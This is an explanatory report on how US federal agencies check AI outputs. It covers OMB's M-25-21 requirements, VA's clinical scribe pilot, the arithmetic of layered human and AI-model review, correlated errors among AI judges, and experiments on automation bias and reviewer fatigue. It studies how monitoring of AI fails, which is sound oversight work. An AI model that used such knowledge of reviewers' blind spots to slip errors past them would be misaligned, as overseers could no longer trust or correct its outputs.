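# Why US federal agencies fail to catch wrong AI outputs, and how they could monitor for them

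## How federal agencies are supposed to check AI outputs

Civilian US federal agencies use artificial intelligence (AI) to draft clinical notes, pick tax returns to examine, sort job applications and flag loans that look fraudulent. An AI output is anything these systems produce that someone may act on, such as a score, label, summary, draft or action. To catch wrong outputs before they deprive someone of a benefit, a job or the right treatment, agencies rely on tests before a system goes into use, employees who review its outputs, and measurements and audits afterward.

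Agencies disclose their uses of AI each year in a public list, the AI use case inventory. The 2025 inventory listed about 3,600 uses, nearly 70% more than the year before, according to *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, an article in FedScoop, a trade news site that covers government technology. FedScoop's *The US government's annual tally of AI uses is on its way* puts the total at 2,133 in 2024 and roughly 700 in 2023. Some of the growth comes from changed reporting requirements, which NASA's spokeswoman said were the reason its entries rose from 18 to 425. Excluding NASA from both years, the increase from 2024 to 2025 was about 50%.

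The inventory also has large gaps. The Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies do not report their uses to it, and civilian agencies leave out uses they cannot make public and research they don't intend to use themselves. Most entries are pilots or systems not yet in use, and about 9% are retired systems. A single entry may be a model that one office is trying out or a chatbot open to every employee of a department, so nobody can work out from the inventory how many AI outputs federal employees act on in a day.

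### Scores and drafts

How an agency can check an AI output depends on the kind of system that produced it. A predictive model takes facts about a case and returns a score or a label. For example, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has worked since 2017 on AI that classifies tax returns and selects issues for examination, according to ExecutiveGov's *TIGTA Recommends IRS Improve AI Risk Documentation*. When an examiner reviews a return that a model flagged, the finding shows whether the flag was right. A correct answer that can be used to score an output is called ground truth. A tax agency gets ground truth late and mostly for the returns it chose to examine, and it may never get it for a return that the model wrongly passed over.

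A generative tool produces new text, images or code in response to an instruction, and its output often has no single right answer. Two good doctors would write different notes on the same visit, so a reviewer can't check an AI-drafted note against one correct version. The note can still be wrong, though. Generative systems sometimes present false or invented content as fact, which people in the field call hallucination, and sometimes leave out something that mattered. To find either error, someone qualified to judge usually has to spend time checking the note against its source, the conversation between doctor and patient.

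### One clinical note, five checks

The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals and clinics for veterans, is piloting Ambient AI Scribe, a tool that listens to a visit and drafts the note for the medical record. *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026) describes the tool. The review comes from the VA's Office of Inspector General (OIG), an independent auditor inside the department that reports to both Congress and the department's head. A draft note could list a blood thinner as current even though the patient said during the visit that he stopped taking it two weeks ago.

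Errors like this are uncommon but not extremely rare. Elham Asgari and colleagues, whose 2025 study VA OIG cites, found hallucinations at a rate of 1.5% in AI-drafted clinical documentation. They judged 44% of those major, meaning that the error could affect diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected. The AI left out sentences with relevant clinical information at a rate of 3.5%, and 17% of those omissions were major. The rates of major errors were therefore about 0.7% for hallucinations and 0.6% for omissions, though they aren't directly comparable because the first concerns what the tool wrote and the second concerns what it should have written. These figures apply to the models and instructions that Asgari's team tested, and newer models may do better.

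The department's first chance to find the blood-thinner problem is pre-deployment testing, which measures a system's performance before it enters real use. For instance, testers might run the scribe on sample visits for which clinicians have already settled what a good note must contain. This is one form of validation, which means checking that a system, or one of its outputs, is right for what it is used for. Unlike later checks, pre-deployment testing can show, before any patient is at risk, that a tool confuses stopped and current medicines in, say, one note out of 200. But the results apply only to the visits the testers sampled and the version they ran.

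The doctor then reads the draft, corrects it and signs it. This is called having a human in the loop, which means a person must approve or correct an output before it takes effect. The doctor is the only check on this note before it enters the record, and she may remember what the patient said because she was in the room. A check's detection rate is the share of wrong outputs it catches; the rest are misses. A reviewer's detection rate can fall because of automation bias or review fatigue. Automation bias, which researchers have measured in experiments, is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking. Review fatigue is the fall in attention and detection that comes with long, repetitive or heavy checking. Omissions are especially hard for a tired reviewer to catch because there is no wrong text to notice. Even an alert doctor sees only her own patients' notes.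 If she and forty colleagues each correct the same mistake about a blood thinner without reporting it, nobody learns that it is recurring.

Post-deployment monitoring is any measurement of a system, continuous or periodic, after it has entered real use. For example, staff might compare a sample of a hundred signed notes each month with recordings of the visits. This would show patterns across clinics and changes over time, which a single note can't show. Accuracy can fall as vendors update their models and clinics begin to see different patients. A gradual loss of accuracy that triggers no error message or alarm is called silent drift, and last year's test results will not reveal it. However, a monthly sample would probably come too late to help the man with the blood thinner.

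A surgeon who postpones an operation because of an AI-written note, then learns that the note was wrong, can report the error. VA staff report medical errors and near misses through the Joint Patient Safety Reporting system, which receives about 180,000 submissions a year. Because staff report what went wrong in practice, their reports can reveal harms that no one thought to test for or measure. This works only if someone notices the harm and recognizes that AI contributed to it. When VA OIG checked, the system had no category for AI, so a safety manager would have filed the surgeon's case under what happened to the patient. The department also could not identify which records AI had helped to write. It has since planned to add an AI category to the reporting system.

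The last check is outside auditors, who seldom look at individual notes but can ask whether anyone ran the other checks at all. The people running a program may have no reason to ask this. The Small Business Administration, which backs loans to small firms, was piloting a tool to detect fraud in pandemic relief loans. Its inspector general found that the agency had left the pilot out of its inventory, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game*. Managers held that the tool fell outside the stricter federal rules, even though it could flag loans as fraudulent. The inspector general disagreed, and careful review inside the pilot would not have settled the dispute.

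Audits are slow. The VA review began in October 2025 and came out in June 2026. Auditors also depend on what an agency has kept. The National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* does not automatically treat prompts or AI-generated drafts as federal records. In some cases, it lets staff destroy even those that are records once the next version exists. Without the AI draft, nobody can compare it with the final document to see what the reviewer changed or let through.

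### What the White House requires

The checks an agency must run depend mainly on a memorandum from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office. OMB's director, Russell Vought, issued the current one, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21), on April 3, 2025. It replaced a Biden administration memorandum of March 2024, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (M-24-10), which had imposed minimum practices on AI that affects people's rights or safety. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, sees similar elements in both but considers the newer one more flexible, with more left to the agencies.

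M-25-21 was still the standard in the autumn of 2026, when the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration audited IRS models against it. No amendment appears to have been published by early December. An executive order of September 2026 has agencies write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence," but the legal definition and earlier documents did not change, according to *What's In A Name?* (2026) by the law firm Arnold & Porter. A separate OMB memorandum of December 2025 covers large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Government Executive (2025) reported that these models must put accuracy first and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete.

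M-25-21 sets its strictest requirements for high-impact AI. A use is high-impact when the AI's output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action that has a legal, material, binding or significant effect on civil rights or privacy; access to jobs, housing, credit or government services; health and safety; or critical infrastructure and strategic assets. The memo also lists fifteen categories of use that agencies must presume to be high-impact, including patient diagnosis and treatment, federal hiring, the identification of criminal suspects and decisions on benefits. An official who thinks a use in one of these categories does not meet the definition must say so in writing to the agency's Chief AI Officer, the executive in charge of its AI.

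Agencies must follow seven minimum practices for any system with this label. Before deployment, an agency must test the system in a way that reflects expected real-world outcomes. If it has no access to the code or the model, it may query the service and observe the outputs, or give test data to the vendor, which then tests its own product and reports the results. The agency must also complete an impact assessment covering the AI's purpose, the quality of its data, its likely effects on the public and a schedule for reassessment. Someone inside the agency who took no part in development reviews the assessment, and a named official signs to accept the risk.

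Once the system is running, the agency must monitor it for adverse effects, train the people who operate it, and provide human oversight suited to the use. Where appropriate, people harmed by an AI-enabled decision must be able to get a timely human review and appeal. Users and the public must have a way to send feedback. The seven practices do not include a dedicated incident-reporting system; appeals and feedback are the closest equivalents.

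Vought says agencies should design monitoring to detect unforeseen circumstances, changes to the system after deployment, and changes in the context of use or the data. He gives no sample size, no interval and no error rate at which an agency must act, and he asks for testing and periodic human review only "where feasible." Operators must undergo periodic training and assessment, but an agency could follow all seven practices without measuring what share of wrong outputs its reviewers catch.

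Agencies had 365 days, until April 3, 2026, to document that they had the practices in place. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reported that some missed the deadline. If a high-impact use does not comply, the agency must safely stop using the AI function. Pilots of limited scale and duration are exempt from the practices if the Chief AI Officer certifies them, though the agency should still apply the practices where it can and let people opt out where possible. The Chief AI Officer may also waive a requirement for a particular system by determining in writing that meeting it would increase risk overall or create an unacceptable impediment to critical operations. The officer must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days and recertify it every year.

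Agencies labeled about 12% of the uses in the 2025 inventory, or roughly 430, as high-impact. They initially presumed that another 110 were high-impact, then decided they were not. Many agencies reasoned that the AI was not a principal basis for the decision. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who contributed to the Biden administration's AI policies, told FedScoop that this can be very hard to determine because AI often informs a person who then decides. She thinks it would be easier to ask whether the AI is part of the decision process at all.

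In *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*, the government's personnel director, Scott Kupor (2026), says that an AI output in hiring is generally not a principal basis for a decision if an official independently reviews the underlying record, evaluates the reasoning and then adopts the work. If officials merely ratify what the AI produced, he considers the use high-impact regardless of the written procedure. VA's inspectors applied much the same logic to their own use of Microsoft's Copilot Chat. They used it to go through interview transcripts and other evidence, confirmed its output against the source material, and concluded that the use was not high-impact.

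The distinction is sensible but hard to apply without evidence. Whether a tool escapes mandatory testing and monitoring now depends on how well people review its outputs, and an agency that does no monitoring has little way to know how well they do. Kupor partly anticipates this problem. For résumé screening, he wants enough sampling and quality assurance to justify the official's reliance on the tool, with particular attention to applicants it would screen out.

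But Vought also tells agencies to remove "unnecessary and bureaucratic requirements that inhibit innovation" and to keep risk management proportionate to the risk. VA leaders took this as a reason to give clinicians general-purpose chat tools quickly, and they compared the tools to search engines. VA OIG rejected the comparison because chat tools compose new text, including entries for medical records, rather than finding existing pages. Of 135 prompts that employees had shared with one another for these tools, 56 were for writing clinical notes. All seven practices apply to a note that Ambient AI Scribe drafts, but at the time of the review none applied to a note on the same visit that a doctor drafted with Copilot Chat. VA has agreed to determine by April 2027 which of the safeguards should apply to both.

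## What calculation shows about how many errors review can catch

How many wrong outputs get past a reviewer depends on how many outputs there are, what share are wrong, and what share of the wrong ones the reviewer catches:

errors that escape = outputs × error rate × (1 − detection rate)

If an office uses AI to draft 10,000 letters a month and 2% of the drafts are wrong, reviewers with a detection rate of 70% will catch 140 of the 200 wrong drafts and miss 60. At five minutes a draft, reading all 10,000 takes about 833 hours a month, which is full-time work for about five people, or about six hours for each error caught. These figures are illustrative, not estimates for any agency. The formula also gives every error the same weight, whether it is a misspelled street name or a wrongly denied benefit.

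### Adding a second reviewer

Suppose the office has a second person read everything the first approved. If she also catches 70% of the errors that reach her, and her misses are unrelated to his, 18 of the 60 errors he missed escape. If she catches only 35% of them, 39 escape, and she spends about 833 hours reading to catch 21 errors, or about 40 hours per error.

The worse result can occur even if she is careful and doesn't defer to him. Suppose 108 of the 200 wrong drafts contain obvious errors that every reviewer spots, such as another person's name at the top. The other 92 contain subtle errors, such as a missing sentence about an appeal deadline, that any reviewer catches 35% of the time. Either reviewer working alone would catch about 140 of the wrong drafts, or 70%. But the first reviewer removes all the obvious errors, so the second sees only subtle ones and catches 35% of them. About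 25 wrong drafts would remain even after a third reviewer. People overestimate layered review when they apply the average detection rate to errors that an earlier reviewer has already missed.

Shared training or an incomplete case file can make this worse, because every reviewer will then miss certain errors. A reviewer who sees a colleague's signature may also read less closely.

An office might use another AI model as its second reviewer because it is cheap, but different models also tend to make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences relate, for instance whether one contradicts the other. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. Kohli calculates the effective number of independent judges as k / (1 + (k − 1)r), where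 k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. With a correlation of 0.39, the nine judges are equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Adding more judges with the same average correlation could not raise that above about 2.6. Some of these "errors" may be defensible readings, though, since the right answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen, and people disagreed on many items.

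Using more accurate models doesn't solve the problem. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on picking the better of two responses. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined multiple-choice questions that two models had both answered wrongly. On one leaderboard, the two models chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third expected by chance. More accurate models chose the same wrong answer more often.

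Buying the checker from a different company therefore protects less than it seems to. Adding weaker models to a panel can make it more independent, but Hossain and colleagues found that the majority vote of their most independent panel was right slightly less often than that of the three strong models alone (91.5% against 93.3%). None of these studies measures how often two human reviewers, or a person and a model, miss the same errors.

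### When the model gets better

Now suppose a new version of the model gets only 0.2% of drafts wrong. Reviewers see one wrong draft in 500 instead of one in 50, their attention slips, and their detection rate falls to 40%. They miss 12 of the 20 wrong drafts.

| Arrangement | Wrong drafts | Caught | Escaped | Review hours per error caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 200 | 140 | 60 | 6 |
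| Two reviewers, independent misses | 200 | 182 | 18 | 9 |
| Two reviewers, shared blind spots | 200 | 161 | 39 | 10 |
| Better model, one less attentive reviewer | 20 | 8 | 12 | 104 |

Review has become much worse, since the share of errors missed has doubled from 30% to 60%. But the people who receive the letters are better off, because the number of errors missed has fallen from 60 to 12. Writers on human oversight often report only the share. In this example, even if the staff approved every draft unread, 20 errors would escape, a third of the original 60.

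More drafts could cancel that gain, however. If the office used the new model to produce 50,000 drafts a month, 60 errors would escape again, even if it had enough staff to read them all. With the original 833 hours, reviewers would have one minute per draft. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, advises organisations to set a maximum load per reviewer, then slow the system down or add reviewers when the work exceeds it.

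The gain would also disappear if the remaining errors were five times as harmful on average, which could happen if a better model mostly eliminates trivial mistakes. Harm also affects how much review time is justified, since 104 hours is reasonable for preventing a dangerous prescription but far too long for fixing a typo.

### Why people may be worst at rare errors

The fall from 70% to 40% is an assumption, but *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) gives a theoretical argument for expecting some fall. Writing about industrial plants and aircraft, Bainbridge argued that designers automate what they know how to automate and leave the operator with the rest, including noticing when the automation fails. The operator then gets little practice, so manual skills deteriorate and rarely used knowledge becomes slower to recall. Yet when the operator has to take over, something unusual has probably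 gone wrong, so the job requires more skill than normal operation did.

Watching for the failure is hard too. Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could not watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happened on it. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An alarm helps, but then someone must notice when the alarm breaks. She calls the resulting job "very boring but very responsible" and concludes that the most successful automated systems may need the most investment in operator training.

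Only part of this applies to reviewing drafts. A chemical plant keeps changing while the operator diagnoses a fault, but a letter stays the same during review, and reading is more active than watching a dial. The point about skill applies better. Someone who used to write benefit decisions knows what a good one contains, but her successor may only ever have approved them. Bainbridge had the same worry about plants where former manual operators were monitoring the machines.

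Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, extend the argument to AI agents, which carry out many steps with little human direction. They argue that oversight matters most in rare events and in situations that call for deep familiarity, and that automation leaves people least prepared for these. Agents make oversight harder still by producing plans, actions and intermediate results faster than anyone can review them.

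They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as people did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, while an agent asks the user to authorise actions in a plan that is still running. This is a good reason to think the user's job is harder, but only experiments can show how well people could learn to do it with training. The argument is also only about the detection rate. Even if it is right, fewer errors may escape overall, as in the example.

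### What a clean sample can establish

Instead of adding another full review, the office could check a random sample of the drafts its reviewers approved. If a share p of them is wrong, the chance that n randomly chosen drafts are all correct is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one error, that must be no more than 5%, so the office needs

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

This comes to 299 drafts if 1% are wrong and about 3,000 if 0.1% are. Smaller samples often contain no wrong drafts just by chance. If 60 of the 10,000 drafts are still wrong, a sample of 100 has a 55% chance of containing none of them. If 12 are still wrong, the chance is 89%.

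The same formula shows how high the error rate could be when a sample contains no errors. Because ln(0.05) is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, an office that finds no errors in n drafts can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) reminded fellow surgeons of this rule in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, when some were claiming operations with no complications. After 100 drafts with no errors, the true error rate could still be 3%, which is higher than the AI's 2% rate before review.

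Researchers also make this mistake. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) studied how AI models behave when their tools occasionally fail. One phase allowed at most 50 trials per condition at the six rarer failure rates. If one trial in 1,000 fails, the chance of seeing no failures in 50 trials is 95%. The first analysis found no failures at the three rarest rates because there were too few trials, not because the models had changed.

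Showing that an update has made a rare error rarer is even harder. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) considers a test of 520 prompts with no failures. Someone who had thought failure rates of 0.1% and 0.05% equally likely should then be only about 56% confident in the lower rate.

Federal auditors have used this kind of sampling for decades. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, calls it discovery sampling in its manual *Statistical Sampling*. The auditor chooses an error rate that would be intolerable, then draws a sample large enough that it would likely include at least one error if the rate were that high. For 500 files and an intolerable rate of 1%, the manual gives a sample of 225, which is fewer than 299 because the population is small and the auditor never draws the same file twice.

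Finding one error does not prove that the error rate is at least the intolerable rate, although the manual says it does. If only one of the 500 files were wrong, a sample of 225 would still include it 45% of the time. One error is a reason to check more files, as GAO also suggests.

These sample sizes assume that the reviewer recognises every error. If she catches only 70% of them, the office needs to check about 4,300 drafts instead of 3,000. As with pre-deployment tests, a clean result applies only to the version and the cases sampled.

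### False alarms

A tool that flags suspicious drafts would let the office read fewer of them. Suppose it flags 90% of wrong drafts and 10% of good ones. With the original model, it would flag 180 wrong drafts and 980 good ones, so 84% of the flagged drafts would be good. Reading all 1,160 would still take 97 hours instead of 833, but nobody would read the 20 wrong drafts the tool missed.

With the better model, the tool flags 18 wrong drafts and 998 good ones. Reviewers spend about 85 hours checking them, almost as long as before. Only about one flagged draft in 56 is wrong, so reviewers may start dismissing flags by habit.

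Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, showed that when computer break-ins are rare, the false alarm rate is what limits the usefulness of software that detects them. The same holds for the office's tool. Raising the share of wrong drafts it flags from 90% to 99% would catch about two more errors a month, while cutting the share of good drafts it flags from 10% to 1% would spare reviewers about 900 false alarms a month.

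The IRS has had this problem with the filters it uses to stop fraudulent refunds, and the arithmetic is the same whether or not the filters use AI. The Taxpayer Advocate Service (2019), an independent office inside the IRS, reported that 63% of the returns stopped by the identity-theft filters between January and early October 2018 were legitimate, as were 81% of those stopped by the other refund-fraud filters. These false alarms delayed legitimate refunds and led to phone calls that staff had to answer. For the identity-theft filters, the Taxpayer Advocate Service (2024) put the share of stopped returns that were legitimate at over 61% in 2021 and an expected 54% in 2023.

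The IRS has since said that it cut the rate at which it selected legitimate returns by 52% in 2024, according to Bloomberg Law's *IRS Prevents Loss of $7 Billion With Identity Theft Detection*. That may not be the same measure as the earlier percentages. With billions of dollars at stake, even a filter that is wrong more often than right can be worth running, but it burdens honest taxpayers.

### The rates an agency doesn't know

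Calculation can't establish the actual error rate, the detection rate or how often reviewers miss the same errors, and an agency's own records may not show them either. Suppose an office knows only that its reviewers corrected 140 drafts last month. That number is equally consistent with reviewers catching 70% of 200 wrong drafts and missing 60, and with reviewers catching 10% of 1,400 and missing 1,260.

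Having two people review the same drafts separately helps somewhat in estimating the total number of errors. If each finds 140 errors and 98 are the same, each has caught 70% of what the other found. If each also caught 70% of all the errors, the total is about 200. This estimate is reliable only if the reviewers' misses are independent. If there are 200 errors but the reviewers share the blind spots described earlier, they would have 119 errors in common, and the same calculation would give a total of about 165, which is 35 too few. Measuring a detection rate directly requires giving reviewers drafts whose errors are already known.

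## Experiments on people who check AI outputs

Researchers have tested reviewers on AI outputs with planted errors, but the results vary too much to give a single detection rate for the formula for escaped errors. People overseeing a coding agent fixed 39% of its hidden defects, while army cadets followed wrong advice about aircraft only about 8% of the time. The results differ partly because reviewers' skill varied and some errors were harder to see, and partly because researchers defined failure differently.

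### A coding agent with hidden defects

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people who knew at least basic Python to build six small functions with a coding agent, an AI system that writes and edits code by itself. The researchers controlled the agent's output so that each participant received two correct functions, two that visibly failed an automatic check, and two with a silent defect, meaning that they passed the check but broke a requirement in the brief. Participants knew that the check covered only basic functionality.

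One of the defective functions was supposed to subtract refunds from a customer's balance but ignored them. Rerunning the example in the brief might not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero.

Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of the 71 tasks with usable results. In 65 of the 71, they did some checking beyond the compulsory test. But in 34 of the 43 failures, they never produced evidence that could have exposed the defect. Instead, they reran an old example, asked the agent to check its own work, or tested for some other problem. In five failures they produced the evidence but misread it, and in four they recognized the defect but failed to fix it. An agency that logged only whether reviewers had checked something would have counted nearly all of these tasks as diligently reviewed.

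Asking participants how sure they were would not have helped much either, because in 79% of the failures they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. They averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others, but some of the extra time presumably went into the repair.

The share of silent defects that participants fixed rose with programming skill, from 17% for beginners to 39% for intermediate programmers and 57% for advanced ones, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. The link between programming skill and fixing defects fits Bainbridge's worry about operators who no longer practice the work themselves.

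Halfway through, the researchers showed participants how their first three functions had done. Participants then fixed 51% of silent defects, up from 28%. They did not check more often, but they more often recognized the defects that their tests exposed. Some of this improvement may come from suspicion that real work would not provoke. One participant said the results had made them think there might be a trap. The 39% average depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose, since participants fixed 8% of them in the hardest task and 75% in the easiest.

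### Doctors given wrong advice

In medicine, researchers can test experts on cases whose diagnosis is already settled. In *Trust or Verify?*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) tested whether errors from ChatGPT would mislead doctors who had taken a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. The 44 physicians, all in Pakistan, had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o, then a widely used OpenAI model. For half of the doctors, the researchers put errors into three of the six recommendations. They intended the errors to be subtle but recognizable to a trained doctor.

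*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that doctors offered sound AI recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, while those offered flawed ones scored 73.3%. The difference was 14 points after statistical adjustment. If all of it came from the three cases with flawed recommendations, the doctors lost about 28 points on those cases. The effect is large given that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, a figure reported in NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

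Automation bias may not explain the whole gap. The comparison group had good advice, which may have raised its scores above what those doctors would have managed alone. A doctor who rejected every wrong recommendation would still have lacked that help. The trial had no group without access to ChatGPT, so the results can't show how much of the gap came from doctors being misled.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, describes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals. Correct AI advice made them far more accurate, and wrong advice made them less accurate than at baseline.

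The most dramatic figures come from radiology. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. As *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, reports the results:

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
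|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the AI's suggestions were right, all three groups did about equally well, so an agency that looked only at those cases would see no benefit from experience. Experience helped when the suggestions were wrong, but even the most experienced readers got more than half of those ratings wrong. These figures may not apply directly to a hospital, because the researchers simulated the AI and the wrong suggestions came soon after a run of ten correct ones.

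Less experienced people may also benefit most from AI. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, AI suggestions improved the diagnoses of less experienced physicians but not those of specialists, and biased suggestions removed much of the improvement. A manager who assigns junior staff to review AI outputs because the tool helps them most may therefore be assigning the people least able to notice its errors.

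*The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia's biomedical informatics department, describes a study in which clinicians deferred more to the AI when they saw its suggestion before making up their own minds. People who review AI-drafted letters or notes nearly always see the AI's version first. Changing what reviewers see can help. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a later trial of 72 physicians in which adding accuracy ratings to ChatGPT's recommendations raised scores by 7.6 points.

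### Officials, the public and cadets

The best-known experiments on government decisions found less deference to machines. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making*, ran three studies in the Netherlands. Participants chose which teacher's contract a school should not renew. They saw a predicted performance score, from either an algorithm or a human expert, and other information that contradicted it. If people defer to machines more than to human experts, participants should have followed the algorithm's score more often than the expert's.

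They did not in either the first study, with 605 participants, or the second, with 904. The second study also tested for selective adherence, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's term for following advice more readily when it matches a stereotype. Participants were more likely to follow a low score when the teacher belonged to an ethnic minority, whether the score came from the algorithm or the expert.

The third study tested 1,345 civil servants, who also showed no extra deference to the algorithm, but no selective adherence either. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suspect that this was because of a scandal shortly before the study, in which the Dutch tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of families of childcare benefit fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. If that explanation is right, officials can be alert to a problem they know about, but the study doesn't show how long that alertness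 lasts.

People who show no automation bias in this sense can still review AI outputs poorly. The Dutch studies tested whether people trust an algorithm more than they trust a human expert, while the medical trials tested whether wrong advice makes people's answers worse. An official who accepts anything that looks authoritative would trust the algorithm no more than the expert, and so would show no bias in the Dutch studies, but would still give worse answers after wrong advice.

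Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seconds to judge whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then received a recommendation, randomly right or wrong, from either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. They changed it 23% of the time.

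Among people advised by an AI, the chance of switching answers rose from 20% for those with the least background in AI to 25% for those with somewhat more, then fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as overconfidence among people who know a little about a subject. But they also counted switches from a wrong answer to a right one. Participants averaged only 2.65 correct answers out of five during practice, when guessing would give 2.5. People who are nearly guessing have good reason to listen to advice, so these results are better evidence of how much people rely on AI than of whether they rely on it too much.

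Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They estimate that the cadets followed wrong advice 8.3% of the time, compared with 18.2% for 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. The cadets also switched their answers nearly twice as often when they were told the source had been extensively tested, but this made almost no difference to the comparison group.

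Military and AI training may explain the cadets' better judgment, as Kahn and colleagues think, but the cadets were also better at identifying aircraft. In practice they got 77% correct, against 52% for the other group. The cadets still showed better judgment after the researchers adjusted for this. The researchers could not adjust as easily for the three years between the surveys, or for the cadets being American while the other group came from nine countries.

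The same paper reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials. This figure probably overstates their distrust, because people counted as following the advice only if they changed their answer. Judging by the number of trials, the 45% includes many cases where people already had the right answer.

### Fatigue, overload and rare errors

People who warn of review fatigue often combine three effects that call for different responses: attention fades over time, people skim or dismiss items when they have too much to review, and they miss more errors when errors are rare. The best measurements of all three come from tasks other than reviewing AI outputs.

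*The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948) describes Norman Mackworth's classic demonstration that attention fades over time. The British air force had wanted to know why radar operators missed submarines. Mackworth had volunteers watch a clock hand for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed about 15% of the jumps in the first half-hour and about 25% after that.

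Checking AI work can also be tiring. Dissanayake and colleagues cite Fan and colleagues (2026), who link repeated checking of AI-written code to mental load and fatigue. But participants in the Dissanayake study fixed more defects in the second half of the session than in the first. Feedback may have outweighed any tiredness, and writing and testing code is more engaging than watching a clock. Reading 200 form letters in a day is probably less engaging than coding but more engaging than watching a clock.

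Reviewers who have too much to check can become less careful even when they are not tired. Ancker and colleagues (2017) studied how 112 primary care clinicians responded to automated reminders in medical records. The likelihood that a clinician accepted a reminder fell by 30% for each additional reminder during a visit, and fell further when reminders were repeated. The clinicians may have been right to dismiss some of them, so the figure is not a detection rate. Mitchell and colleagues describe a similar habit among users of AI agents, who approve so many requests that they stop reading them closely.

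A lack of time has similar effects on federal staff. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026), a theoretical paper on limiting the work sent to reviewers, cites a study of patent examiners whose promotions left them fewer hours for each application. They searched less for earlier inventions and granted more patents, and the patents they granted were less likely to be valid. The examiners were doing their real jobs, but they were reviewing applications from people, not AI outputs.

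People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which is called the prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, had volunteers look for tools among other objects in an artificial baggage-screening task. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, 16% when 10% did, and 30% when 1% did.

The volunteers gave up on each image sooner when they rarely found anything. Later work by Wolfe's group found that people also become more likely to answer "nothing there" when in doubt, so they raise fewer false alarms but miss more. This shift makes sense if the aim is to be right as often as possible, but not if a miss does far more harm than a false alarm. Rest breaks would not solve the problem, because the searchers aren't necessarily tired.

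Fleck and Mitroff (2007) objected that many of the misses were hasty keypresses. When they let people correct their previous answer, the effect almost disappeared. Wolfe's group replied that in harder searches, closer to real baggage screening, people still missed many rare targets even when they could correct their answers.

| Effect | Where researchers measured it | Size | Evidence from review of AI outputs |
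|---|---|---|---|
| Attention fades | Watching a clock hand (Mackworth) | Misses rise from about 15% to about 25% after half an hour | Checking AI code is linked to fatigue, but coders improved during a session |
| Overload | Reminders in medical records (Ancker and colleagues) | Likelihood of acceptance falls 30% per extra reminder | Descriptions of approval fatigue among users of agents |
| Errors are rare | Simulated baggage search (Wolfe and colleagues) | Misses rise from 7% to 30% as targets go from 50% to 1% of images | Suggestive results from the coding study |

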